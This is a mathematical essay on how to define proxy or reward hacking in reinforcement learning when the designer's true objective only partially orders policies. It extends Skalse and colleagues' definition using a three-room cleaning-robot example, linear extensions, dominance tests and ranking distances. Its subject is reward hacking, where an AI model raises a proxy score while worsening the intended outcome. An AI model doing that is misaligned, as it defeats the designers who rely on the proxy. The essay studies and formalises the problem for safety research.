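# Defining proxy hacking when the true objective is only a partial order

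## Proxies, hacking and policies that cannot be ranked

A proxy is a measure that someone optimises in place of the objective they care about. Proxy hacking, usually called reward hacking in the machine-learning literature, occurs when optimisation improves the proxy but worsens results on the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention well-known cases in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, and universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look selective and improve their ratings. Goodhart's law is the general tendency of a measure to fail once people optimise it.

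The same paper contains the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares how the proxy and the true objective rank an agent's possible behaviours, and counts the proxy as hackable if the rankings disagree in a certain way. Both rankings must be complete, meaning that of any two behaviours, either one is better or they are equally good. But a designer's objective may be incomplete. For example, someone who wants a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen may have no view about which matters more. If the objective leaves two behaviours unranked and the proxy ranks one above the other, it is unclear whether the proxy is wrong, and Skalse and colleagues did not write their definition for that case.

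### How rewards rank policies

The definition belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does, possibly at random, in each situation. A reward function attaches a number to each action in each situation. When the agent follows a policy it produces a trajectory, a sequence of situations, actions and rewards, and the return of the trajectory is the sum of those rewards with later ones counting for less:

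G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 1.75. The environment or the policy may be random, so one policy can lead to many trajectories. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected return, which is the average return over trajectories weighted by their probability.

Ordering policies by value gives a complete ranking, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Only this ranking matters for hacking, so doubling every reward makes no difference, since it changes the values but not their order. Skalse and colleagues point out that their definitions depend only on the policy orderings, so we can ask what happens when one of the orderings does not come from a reward function.

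Their simplest example is a household robot that can clean any of three rooms, the attic (A), the bedroom (B) and the kitchen (K). A policy is the set of rooms the robot cleans. There are eight policies, from cleaning nothing to {A,B,K}, which gives 28 pairs to compare. A reward function assigns a number to each room, and the value of a policy is the sum over the rooms cleaned. Under the rewards (1, 2, 3), listed in the order A, B, K, the policy {A,K} has value 4. The robot could also randomise, such as by tossing a coin between {A} and {B,K}. Randomised policies change the theorems a good deal, but the eight fixed ones are enough to state the problem.

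### The 2022 definition

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂, with values J₁ and J₂, are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable. A pair that meets the condition is a reversal, meaning that the two reward functions strictly rank its policies in opposite orders.

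Suppose the true rewards for the robot are (1, 1, 1), so that every room counts equally, and the designer uses the proxy (1, 0, 0), which rewards only a clean attic. The proxy gives {A} a value of 1 and {B,K} a value of 0, while their true values are 1 and 2. This is the only reversal among the 28 pairs of policies, but one is enough to make the proxy hackable. The proxy (1, 1, 0), which leaves out only the kitchen, is unhackable. When it gives two policies different values, the missing room is never enough to reverse their ranking. It can also give the same value to two policies that the true reward ranks, such as {A} and {A,K}, but a tie is not a reversal because both inequalities in the definition are strict.

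The definition is symmetric, so exchanging the proxy and the true reward does not change whether the pair is hackable. It still covers the concern about optimising only the proxy, because any reversal gives a step, in one direction, that raises the proxy and lowers the true value. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines reward hacking as such a step: a change of policy that raises the return under the training reward and lowers the return under the intended reward. Such a step exists among the available policies exactly when the two rewards are hackable. The two notions differ in that the 2022 definition does not address which steps a given training run takes.

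Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which policies a learning algorithm will pass through or whether it will find the best one, because they argue that nobody can predict either well. This makes their standard demanding. If the robot can randomise freely, two reward functions avoid every reversal only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. With a finite set of policies, other pairs can also avoid reversals.

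"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls its own definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A complicated behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward counts as a reversal, even though optimising the proxy is unlikely to produce it. The paper's example is a dishwashing robot that might, in principle, solve climate change. Simple behaviours of this kind are more worrying, because an agent may find them early in training, when they make the proxy look trustworthy, and abandon them as the proxy score rises further. Hackability also does not guarantee that hacking will occur.

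Later papers have kept the definition and repeated the complaint. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as canonical and particularly strict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the idea from reward functions to an agent's model of its environment, calls it "binary and restrictive". Under the definition, a tiny reversal counts as much as a disastrous one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar but broader complaint that theoretical work on misspecified objectives typically does not separate merely suboptimal outcomes, such as a robot knocking over a vase, from catastrophes.

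Skalse and colleagues suggest adding a tolerance, so that a misranked pair counts only if the true values differ by more than some ε. The Edinburgh and Stanford researchers work out a version for models of the environment, in which the true and proxy values must both differ by more than ε. The robot's reversal has a difference of 1 in each, so it would still count under any tolerance below 1. But a tolerance requires knowing how far apart two policies are in value, and a partial order alone doesn't provide that. Skalse and colleagues also suggest counting the misranked pairs, which would still be possible with a partial order.

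### Orders with gaps

Now suppose the true objective ranks one policy above another exactly when it includes every room the other includes and at least one more. Then {A,B} ranks above {A}, and {A,B,K} ranks above every other policy, but neither {A} nor {B} ranks above the other. This ranking is a partial order. It is transitive (if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z), it may leave pairs unranked, and it has no ties between different policies.

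Two different policies tie when they are ranked as equally good, as {A} and {B} are under the rewards (1, 1, 1). A ranking that allows both ties and unranked pairs is a partial preorder. If the household did not care at all about the attic, {B} and {A,B} would tie, and {B} and {K} could still be unranked.

Two policies are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow for this in human feedback. An expert compares two trajectories and answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The usual practice is to discard "incomparable" answers, but Drago and colleagues treat them as information because they show where objectives such as speed and safety conflict.

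One policy dominates another when it is strictly better by the true objective. If the true objective consists of several reward functions, this means being at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The robot's objective can be described either way. If each room has its own reward function, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then {A,B} dominates {A} because it is as good on the attic and the kitchen and better on the bedroom. The proxy (1, 0, 0) is then just one of the three true reward functions.

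A policy is maximal if no available policy dominates it. With all eight policies available, only {A,B,K} is maximal. If the battery lasts for at most two rooms, {A,B}, {A,K} and {B,K} are all maximal, and no two of them are comparable. In that case "optimal" doesn't refer to a single level of performance, although it would if every policy had a numerical value.

A linear extension is a complete ranking without ties that keeps every comparison the partial order makes and fills in the rest. Skalse and colleagues use the rewards (1, 1.5, 2) and (1, 1.5, 3) for another purpose, but each set gives the eight policies eight different values. Both resulting rankings are linear extensions of the partial order in which adding a room makes a policy better. They disagree only about {A,B} and {K}. {A,B} has value 2.5 in both, whereas {K} has value 2 in the first and 3 in the second. The proxy (1, 1, 1),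 which ranks {A,B} above {K}, is unhackable with respect to (1, 1.5, 2) and hackable with respect to (1, 1.5, 3). Whether a proxy is hackable can therefore depend on how a single missing comparison is filled in.

### Why a missing comparison is not a tie

The small improvement argument is the standard objection to treating an unranked pair as a tie and applying the 2022 definition unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the original careers were not equally good.

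The same argument applies to the robot without relying on intuition. Suppose {A} and {B} were tied. The policy {A,K} is better than {A}, so it would also have to be better than {B}. But {A,K} does not include the bedroom, and the objective leaves it unranked against {B}, so {A} and {B} are not tied. Philosophers dispute whether the argument works for careers, where a hidden or vague ranking might explain why two careers seem unranked, but an order that a designer has written down has no hidden ranking behind it.

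No single reward function can therefore match the robot's objective exactly, because the objective leaves some pairs of policies unranked, while any two numbers are either ranked or tied. A reward function can only respect the comparisons that the objective does make. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) adopt this weaker requirement in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where they define one kind of task as a partial order over policies and ask whether some reward function realises it. Their description is less precise than their mathematics. They say that the designer may sort some policies into great, good and bad and "remain indifferent to the rest", which could mean either a tie or no comparison. Training data can blur the same distinction. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) observe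 that annotators who must always choose one of two answers cannot report that they find the answers incomparable.

The difference between a tie and a gap matters for hacking because a reversal requires the proxy and the true objective to strictly rank two policies in opposite orders, which is impossible if the true objective ties them. Treating every pair of policies the true objective cannot rank as tied therefore assumes, without argument, that no proxy ranking of those pairs can count as hacking.

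### The robot with an incomplete objective

The principle that more of the same rooms is better ranks 19 of the 28 pairs. When one policy includes another, each of the three rooms is in both, in the larger one only, or in neither. That makes 3³ = 27 combinations, and removing the 8 in which the two policies are the same leaves 19. The table compares how the old true rewards and the proxy rank the other nine pairs.

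| Unranked pair | Better by (1, 1, 1) | Better by the proxy (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} and {B} | tie | {A} |
| {A} and {K} | tie | {A} |
| {B} and {K} | tie | tie |
| {A,B} and {A,K} | tie | tie |
| {A,B} and {B,K} | tie | {A,B} |
| {A,K} and {B,K} | tie | {A,K} |
| {A} and {B,K} | {B,K} | {A} |
| {B} and {A,K} | {A,K} | {A,K} |
| {K} and {A,B} | {A,B} | {A,B} |

The pair that made the proxy hackable, {A} and {B,K}, is among the nine unranked pairs. The proxy makes no mistake on the 19 ranked pairs. It agrees with the true objective on nine of them and ties the other ten. The same is true of any proxy with non-negative rewards, in that it cannot rank a policy below one that cleans only some of the same rooms. Skalse and colleagues include a diagram of this order in their appendix, as the structure common to every assignment of non-negative rewards to the rooms. A proxy can reverse a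 ranked pair only if it gives some room a negative reward. For example, the rewards (1, −1, 0) penalise the robot for cleaning the bedroom and so put {A} above {A,B}, which is a mistake however the unranked pairs are ordered.

It is harder to say whether (1, 0, 0) is still hackable. The designer has never held that {B,K} is better than {A}, so the proxy violates no stated preference. But the proxy ranks seven pairs that the objective leaves unranked, and a robot trained on it has no incentive to clean two of the three rooms.

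Proxy hacking has three candidate definitions. Under the first, a proxy is hackable if it reverses the order of two policies in at least one linear extension of the true objective, or, in a more lenient version, only if it does so in every linear extension. Under the second, a proxy is hackable only if it ranks some policy above one that dominates it, so (1, 0, 0) is not hackable. The third compares the policies that score highest on the proxy with the maximal policies of the true objective, and (1, 0, 0) fails this test because it scores {A} as high as {A,B,K}.

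## Proofs for fixed policies: checking every linear extension

The first candidate definition fills in the missing comparisons to get a linear extension, then applies the 2022 test. A partial order usually has many linear extensions, and the result can depend on which one is used. The robot's proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable against the extension from the rewards (1, 1.5, 2), where {B,K} has value 3.5 and {A} has value 1. It is unhackable against the extension from (4, 2, 1), where {A} has value 4 and {B,K} has value 3, so every set with the attic ranks above every set without it.

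There are three ways to combine such verdicts. Under the lenient reading, a proxy is hackable only if it is hackable against every linear extension. Under the strict reading, one extension is enough. Under the share reading, the share of extensions against which the proxy is hackable must meet a threshold, such as half. The lenient and strict readings reduce to simple conditions on pairs of policies, at least when there are finitely many policies and the agent cannot randomise between them.

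### Every partial order has a linear extension

Edward Szpilrajn's extension theorem, published in 1930, states that every partial order has at least one linear extension. If a partial order had none, the lenient reading would make every proxy hackable, because no extension could serve as a counterexample. For a finite list of policies, one can build a linear extension by repeatedly taking a policy that no other remaining policy dominates and placing it next in the ranking. Such a policy always exists. Otherwise one could keep moving from each policy to a better one, and on a finite list that would eventually lead back to an earlier policy, which transitivity would make better than itself. The finished ranking keeps every comparison in the partial order, because each policy is ranked after all the policies that dominate it.

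The strict reading needs a slightly stronger fact, which is that if x and y are incomparable, some linear extension puts x above y and another puts y above x. To put x above y, we rank x and everything better than x above y and everything worse than y. These added comparisons could contradict an old one only if y was already above x, and by assumption it was not. The enlarged order is still transitive, so the procedure above turns it into a linear extension with x above y. The proof needs the axiom of choice only when the set of policies is infinite.

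### Hackable against every extension

Suppose the proxy gives each policy x a number J(x), and the true objective has no ties. Then the proxy is hackable against every linear extension exactly when it has a reversal with the partial order itself, meaning it scores some policy above one that dominates it.

One direction is immediate. If the true objective ranks y above x but the proxy scores x higher, every linear extension also ranks y above x and so conflicts with the proxy.

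For the other direction, suppose there is no reversal. Take any linear extension E of the true objective and define a new ranking L as follows:

L puts x above y if J(x) > J(y), or if J(x) = J(y) and E puts x above y.

L ranks by the proxy and uses E to break ties, so it ranks every pair strictly. It also keeps every true comparison. If the true objective ranks x above y, then J(x) cannot be lower than J(y), because that would be a reversal. If J(x) is higher, L puts x above y by the proxy, and if the scores are equal, it does so because E does. So L is a linear extension of the true objective, and it agrees with every strict preference of the proxy. The proxy is therefore unhackable against L, so it cannot be hackable against every extension.

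With the proxy (1, 0, 0) and the extension from (1, 1.5, 2), the construction gives the ranking {A,B,K}, {A,K}, {A,B}, {A}, {B,K}, {K}, {B}, and last, cleaning nothing. A household that cared enormously about its attic would rank the policies this way, and the stated objective doesn't rule out such a household.

The lenient reading therefore requires no search through extensions, only a check of whether the proxy reverses any of the pairs that the true objective ranks (19 in the robot's case). The dominance definition applies the same test, so the two candidates coincide for fixed policies. The test is very easy to pass when the objective ranks few pairs. If the designer ranks no pairs, every proxy passes, because the designer might have chosen any ranking the proxy gives.

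### Hackable against no extension

Under the strict reading, a proxy is safe only if it is unhackable against all extensions. This holds exactly when every strict preference of the proxy is also a strict preference of the true objective.

If every strict proxy preference is also a true preference, every extension preserves it, so no extension conflicts with the proxy. Conversely, suppose the proxy scores x above y but the true objective does not rank x above y. Without ties, either the true objective ranks y above x, and so does every extension, or the two policies are incomparable, and some extension ranks y above x. In both cases, the proxy is hackable against at least one extension.

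A safe proxy must give equal scores to any two incomparable policies. This condition is stricter than it looks because equality is transitive. In a graph with a node for each policy and an edge between each incomparable pair, a safe proxy must give the same score to any two policies connected by a path, even if the true objective ranks one above the other.

A safe proxy can still give different scores to different connected parts. Suppose that a and b lie in different parts and a ranks above b. Any policy a′ that is incomparable to a is in the same part as a, so it must be comparable to b. If b ranked above a′, then a would also rank above a′, but a and a′ are incomparable. So a′ ranks above b. The same argument works for policies incomparable to b. Repeating it along the lines that connect incomparable policies shows that every policy in a's part ranks above every policy in b's part. The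 safe proxies are therefore those that give every policy in a part the same score and never score a higher part below a lower one.

For the robot, cleaning everything and cleaning nothing are each comparable to every other policy, so each forms a part of its own. The other six policies form a single part, because {A}, {B} and {K} are incomparable with each other and each is incomparable with the pair of other rooms. A safe proxy can therefore reward a completely clean house or penalise doing nothing, but it cannot distinguish one clean room from two. If the proxy must add up a reward for each room, it cannot even reward a completely clean house or penalise doing nothing. {A}, {B} and {A,B} must have the same value, so the rewards for A and B are zero. The kitchen's reward must be zero for the same reason, so the only safe proxy is the constant one, (0, 0, 0).

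In seeming contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward function, there is a non-constant reward function that is unhackable with respect to the true one and ranks the policies differently. The proof changes the true reward continuously into its negative, along a path that avoids constant rewards. By the end, every strict preference has reversed. Since values change continuously, a preference must pass through a tie before it reverses. At the first such tie, the reward gives equal value to two policies that the true reward ranks strictly, but no preference has reversed yet.

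The theorem as stated assumes only that two policies have different visit counts (the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each situation), which is not quite enough. If there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, a non-constant proxy either ranks them the same way or reverses the ranking. The argument works when the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, which is true for the robot.

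Under the strict reading, the theorem does not carry over to a partial order, because its proof starts from a safe proxy. A true reward function provides one, since it is a safe proxy for itself. But no non-constant room reward is safe for the robot's partial order, because each one ranks some pair in the opposite order from one of the extensions.

Their notion of simplification is narrower than unhackability. One reward function simplifies another if it turns at least one strict preference into a tie, keeps all existing ties and reverses no preferences. The rewards (1, 1, 1) simplify (1, 1.5, 2) by ignoring the differences between rooms. By contrast, (1, 1, 0) is unhackable with respect to (1, 1, 1) but does not simplify it, because it ranks {A} above {K}, while the true reward ranks them equally.

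The robot's policies are corners of a three-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each room. Each tie fixes a direction in which the simplified reward may not change. Skalse and colleagues show that a non-constant simplification exists exactly when at least two dimensions remain free. The rewards (1, 2, 3) tie only {A,B} with {K}, which leaves two dimensions free, and (1, 1, 2) is a simplification. The rewards (1, 1, 1) tie all the single rooms, which leaves one dimension free, so the only possible change is to multiply every reward by the same number.

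If a reward function gives the eight policies eight different values, there are no ties to reduce the available dimensions, so the robot always has a non-constant simplification. Each linear extension that room rewards produce therefore has a useful safe proxy, but no single useful proxy is safe for all of them. A designer who would accept any completion of the objective can choose one and then simplify it, but the resulting proxy won't be safe for every completion.

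### Ties in the objective and gaps in the proxy

The lenient reading reduces to a search for reversals only because the proxy ranks everything and the true objective has no ties. If either assumption fails, every extension can conflict with the proxy even if no pair is reversed.

If the true objective is a partial preorder, an extension must keep its ties as well as its strict preferences. Suppose a household does not care whether the robot cleans the bedroom in the morning (x) or the afternoon (y), but prefers a scrubbed kitchen (u) to a swept one (v). It has no view on how the bedroom compares with the kitchen. A proxy ranks the four policies in the order x, u, v, y. The only strict true preference is for u over v, and the proxy also ranks u above v, so there is no reversal.

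Every completion of the household's ranking contains a pair that the proxy reverses. A completed ranking must place a clean bedroom at the same level for both times of day. If a clean bedroom is at least as good as a scrubbed kitchen, it is better than a swept kitchen, but the proxy puts v above y. If a scrubbed kitchen is better than a clean bedroom, the reversed pair is x and u, because the proxy puts x above u.

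Next, suppose the proxy is incomplete, perhaps because it combines several measures and ranks only the pairs on which they agree. Say it ranks only x above y and z above w, while the true objective ranks only y above z and w above x. The two rankings don't directly disagree, because no pair is ranked by both. But a linear extension of the true objective that agreed with the proxy would have to rank x above y, y above z, z above w and w above x, which is a cycle. Every linear extension must therefore reverse the proxy on at least one of the proxy's two pairs.

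A single test covers all these cases. It uses a graph with an arrow from policy a to policy b if the true objective ranks a at least as high as b, or if the proxy ranks a strictly above b. Some extension avoids every reversal exactly when no loop of arrows contains a strict preference of the true objective. If there is such a loop, an extension without reversals would have to rank a policy strictly above itself. If there is none, following the arrows gives a consistent ranking, possibly with gaps, and the version of Szpilrajn's theorem that allows ties guarantees that this ranking can be completed.

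The test also explains why checking pairs was enough before. If the proxy ranks everything, the true objective has no ties and there are no reversals, the proxy score never rises along an arrow. The score must therefore stay constant around any closed loop, so the loop would consist only of strict true preferences, and those cannot form a loop. If the true objective has ties or the proxy is incomplete, there can be a conflict under the lenient reading that a pair-by-pair dominance test misses. The household with the indifferent bedroom suggests that such a conflict should count, because no view the household could form about the bedroom and the kitchen would justify the proxy.

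### What share of extensions conflict with the proxy

The share reading is a compromise between one extension and all of them. For the robot, the extensions are easy to count. Each one has cleaning nothing at the bottom and {A,B,K} at the top, so only the order of the six middle policies can vary. The lowest two of these must be single rooms, which can be chosen and ordered in 3 × 2 = 6 ways. If the third is the remaining single room, the three pairs can follow in any of 6 orders. If the third is the pair made of the first two rooms, the remaining room must come next, and the last two pairs can follow in 2 orders. There are therefore 6 × (6 + 2) = 48 extensions.

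The proxy (1, 0, 0) agrees with an extension only if all four sets with the attic rank above all four sets without it. {A} is always the lowest set with the attic and {B,K} the highest without it, so this requires {A} to rank above {B,K}. That happens in only 4 extensions, where the order from the bottom is {B} and {K} in either order, then {B,K}, then {A}, then {A,B} and {A,K} in either order. The other 44 rank {B,K} above {A}, so the proxy is hackable against 44 of the 48 extensions, or 92%.

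However, many of the 48 rankings do not correspond to any set of room values. If the value of a set is the sum of its rooms' positive values, the order of the three single rooms determines every comparison except whether the most valuable room outweighs the other two together. The rooms have 6 possible orders and this comparison has 2 possible results, so room values produce 12 of the 48 extensions. {A} outweighs {B,K} in 2 of them, and the proxy is hackable against the other 10, or 83%.

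A third method draws the room values at random. If they are drawn uniformly from all positive values that sum to one, {A} ranks above {B,K} when the attic's value exceeds one half. This has probability 25%, so the proxy is hackable with probability 75%. If each value is instead drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the 12 rankings are equally likely and the probability is again 83%. The results differ because, when the values must sum to one, a ranking in which one room is worth more than the other two combined is three times as likely as the corresponding ranking in which it is not.

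The same methods applied to other proxies give larger differences.

| Proxy | Hackable among all 48 extensions | Hackable among the 12 from room values | Probability for random values summing to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 12 (25%) | 6 (50%) | 75% |
| (1, 1, 0) | 42 (88%) | 8 (67%) | 67% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 44 (92%) | 10 (83%) | 75% |
| (1, −1, 0) | 48 (100%) | 12 (100%) | 100% |

The proxy that rewards all rooms equally conflicts with a quarter of all extensions but with three quarters of randomly drawn values. It is much safer than (1, 1, 0) if we count all extensions, but slightly less safe if we draw values at random. So a rule such as "hackable if at least 70% of extensions conflict" has no meaning until we specify which extensions to count and how to weight them.

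Statisticians who use random linear extensions have a reason for the probabilities they assign. In *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data*, Jiang and Nicholls (2024) study the order in which bishops appear as witnesses in twelfth-century legal documents. Their starting model treats each list as a queue that respects a social hierarchy, with every permitted order equally likely, and they justify it by describing how such a queue might form. When a designer has not compared a clean attic with a clean bedroom and kitchen, no such process generates an order, so nothing justifies treating the 48 extensions, or the 12, as equally likely, or choosing any particular distribution over room values.

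The endpoints do not have this problem. The proxy (1, −1, 0) has a reversal with the true objective and scores 100% by every method, while (0, 0, 0) would score 0%. The set of extensions must be rich enough to decide the strict reading. Jiang and Nicholls define the intersection of several rankings as the partial order that keeps only the comparisons on which they all agree. The rewards (4, 2, 1), (1, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 4) produce three rankings whose intersection is exactly the robot's order. Those three are enough, because any proxy preference that is not a true preference conflicts with at least one of them.

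These three are not enough for the lenient reading. Each ranks one room above the other two combined, so the proxy (1, 1, 1) is hackable against all three, even though it has no reversal with the objective and agrees with 36 of the 48 extensions.

### Counting reversed pairs

A share of extensions does not measure how badly the proxy conflicts with each one. Kendall's distance, a standard statistical measure, counts the pairs that two complete rankings order differently. Researchers have adapted it to incomplete rankings in several ways, some of which correspond closely to the readings of hackability.

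*Partial order similarity based on mutual information* (Tibély, Pollner and Palla, 2016) describes two versions of the Kendall distance for partial orders. The nearest-neighbour distance is the smallest Kendall distance between any linear extension of one order and any linear extension of the other. If the proxy has ties, its extensions are the different ways of breaking them. The nearest-neighbour distance is zero exactly when the proxy and the true objective share an extension. The ranking L constructed above is such an extension, so a complete proxy for a true objective without ties is hackable under the lenient reading exactly when the distance is positive.

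The worst-case distance, or Hausdorff distance, is the larger of two numbers. The first is the distance from the hardest-to-match extension of one order to the closest extension of the other, and the second is the same with the roles exchanged. This symmetry is wrong for hacking, because a constant proxy cannot be hacked but still has a positive Hausdorff distance, since many ways of breaking its ties contradict the true objective. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) defines a one-sided version for rankings with ties that fits better. If we measure from the hardest-to-match extension of the true objective to the closest extension of the proxy, the distance is zero exactly when the proxy is safe under the strict reading.

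For the robot's proxy (1, 0, 0), the nearest-neighbour distance is 0 and the one-sided worst case is 6. The proxy strictly ranks seven pairs that the true objective leaves open, but no extension can reverse all seven, because putting both {K} above {A,B} and {B} above {A,K} would create a cycle. The proxy (1, 1, 1) also has a nearest-neighbour distance of 0, but its worst case is only 1. Averaged over all 48 extensions, the number of reversed pairs is about 3.1 for (1, 0, 0) and 0.25 for (1, 1, 1). These figures separate the two proxies more clearly than a yes-or-no verdict, though the averages depend on the weights, as shares do.

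Averaging can also give two identical incomplete rankings a positive distance. This happens in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (Ha and Haddawy, 1998), which defines the distance between two incomplete rankings as the average over pairs of their linear extensions. Two extensions drawn independently from the robot's 48 disagree on about 3.5 pairs on average, so a perfect copy of the objective would not match it by this measure. Ha and Haddawy accept this because their rankings describe two people whose full preferences may differ. They built a film recommender to find users with similar tastes, and a gap in a ranking means the user has not yet been asked about that pair. If the true objective really leaves two policies unranked, the average counts disagreements about a comparison that the objective does not make.

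They also suggest reporting the smallest and largest distances as an interval. This avoids weighting the extensions, although a partial order can have so many extensions that finding the exact endpoints is impractical.

### Extensions that a reward function can produce

A gap like the one between the robot's 48 extensions and 12 occurs in most environments, because reward functions can produce only some of the possible rankings of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. Action 0 takes the agent to state 0 and action 1 takes it to state 1. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. There are four fixed policies and therefore 24 strict rankings, of which reward functions can produce only 12.

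The reason is that a policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the corresponding visit count. Write πᵢⱼ for the policy that takes action i in state 0 and action j in state 1. Working out the four sets of visit counts shows that, whatever the rewards,

2J(π₀₀) + 2J(π₁₁) = 3J(π₀₁) + J(π₁₀).

The two policies on the left therefore cannot both be better or both be worse than the two on the right. This excludes 8 of the 24 rankings, and the unequal coefficients on the right exclude another 4.

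A partial order requires less than a complete ranking, so a reward function may have several ways to respect it, but there may also be none. Abel and colleagues prove that for some partial orders, no reward function respects every comparison listed, even if rewards can depend on the current state, the action and the next state. The result relies on rewards not depending on earlier history.

Their counterexample also has two states and two actions, and the agent should take action 1 in exactly one of the states. The policies π₁₂ and π₂₁ (action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other) must rank above π₁₁ and π₂₂. Suppose that the agent visits the two states in turn, whatever it does. A policy's value is then one amount for its action in the first state plus another for its action in the second, so

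J(π₁₂) + J(π₂₁) = J(π₁₁) + J(π₂₂).

The two policies on the left cannot both be better than the two on the right. According to Abel and colleagues, changing the discount factor or the effects of the actions does not change this. They give a more familiar task of the same kind, which is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

Suppose a proxy reward only has to avoid reversals, so it may tie policies that the true objective ranks. The equation then forces all four values to be equal. So although the partial order has linear extensions, such as π₁₂, π₂₁, π₁₁, π₂₂, every non-constant proxy that comes from a reward function reverses some true preference. The finite-set theorem of Skalse and colleagues therefore fails here even under the lenient reading, because it assumes that the true objective is a reward function, and this one is not.

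When some reward function realises the true objective, the lenient result holds even if only extensions that come from reward functions count. Let R be such a function, and let P be a proxy reward that has no reversals with the objective. Consider the reward P + εR for a small positive ε. If the objective ranks x above y, then P scores x at least as high as y and R scores it strictly higher, so the sum also ranks x above y. If P scores x strictly higher than y, a small enough ε preserves that order. The combined reward therefore respects the true objective and agrees with the proxy. With P = (1, 0, 0), R = (1, 2, 4) and ε = 0.1, the combined reward is (1.1, 0.2, 0.4), which gives the attic the most weight.

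Abel and colleagues also show how to find R if it exists. Each listed comparison becomes a linear inequality requiring the total reward, weighted by visit counts, to be higher for the better policy than for the worse one by some margin. A linear programme, a standard method for solving such inequalities together, either finds suitable rewards or shows that there are none. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of comparisons. The answer depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues construct two environments in which the same actions have opposite effects, and a task that some reward function realises in each environment but no single reward function realises in both.

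Their experiments test a simpler type of task, in which every acceptable policy must be better than every unacceptable one. In small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting and used a linear programme to check how many had a suitable reward function. In nearly every setting, some sets had none, and the fraction that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The task type is narrow, but the results show that unrealisable objectives also arise outside specially built examples.

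The experiments also compare requiring all acceptable policies to have the same value with leaving them unranked against each other, so that they need only be better than the unacceptable ones. Reward functions could express many sets of acceptable policies in the unranked version that they could not express with ties. For example, suppose there are two states, and π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable but π₂₂ is not. Rewarding action 1 in both states gives π₂₂ the lowest value, which satisfies the unranked version. But if the three acceptable policies must tie, the equation above gives π₂₂ the same value as the others. Treating unranked policies as tied can therefore make an achievable objective impossible to express.

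Richer ways of specifying objectives can produce rankings that ordinary rewards cannot. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms, including temporal logic and reward machines, which let rewards depend on a record of past events. It finds that several can each express objectives that the others cannot. But all 17, as defined there, rank every pair of policies, with ties allowed. Changing the formalism changes which completions of a partial order are available, and therefore what share of them conflicts with a given proxy, but it does not let the designer leave two policies unranked.

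## Proofs for randomised policies: requiring dominance

The second candidate definition relies on dominance alone and can be applied as a lenient or a strict test. The lenient test counts a rise in the proxy as a hack only when the old policy dominates the new one. The strict test counts a rise in the proxy as safe only when the new policy dominates the old one. The tests disagree about moves between incomparable policies, which only the lenient test allows.

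A proxy passes the lenient test if it has no reversal. For a finite list of fixed policies and a true objective without ties, the two tests match the lenient and strict readings of the first candidate definition. An agent that can randomise has infinitely many policies and can change most of them slightly in any direction, which makes both tests harder to pass. If the true objective consists of several rewards, a proxy reward passes the lenient test only if it is a weighted sum of them. Only a constant proxy passes the strict test, unless the true rewards all rank policies the same way.

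### Why randomising makes reversals hard to avoid

With the true rewards (1, 1, 1), the cleaning robot's proxy (1, 1, 0) was unhackable for fixed policies. If the robot instead cleans each room with some probability, its expected reward depends only on the three probabilities, so we can describe a policy by a point such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Moving from there to (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) raises the proxy value from 1 to 1.1 but lowers the true value from 1.5 to 1.4, so the proxy is now hackable.

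Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-constant reward functions without a reversal must rank all the policies in the set identically. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every other policy with sufficiently close action probabilities.

The reason is that value is linear in visit counts. If a change of policy alters the visit counts by d, the value under R changes by R·d, the sum of the entries of R multiplied by the matching entries of d. Think of two rewards R₁ and R₂ as arrows. If they point the same way, one is a positive multiple of the other and they rank policies identically. If they do not, consider the change

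d = R₁/|R₁| − R₂/|R₂|,

where |R| is the length of the arrow. With θ as the angle between the arrows,

R₁·d = |R₁|(1 − cos θ) and R₂·d = −|R₂|(1 − cos θ).

For every angle except zero, the first value rises and the second falls. Shrinking d does not change either sign, and inside an open set a small enough step in any direction reaches another available policy, so there is a reversal.

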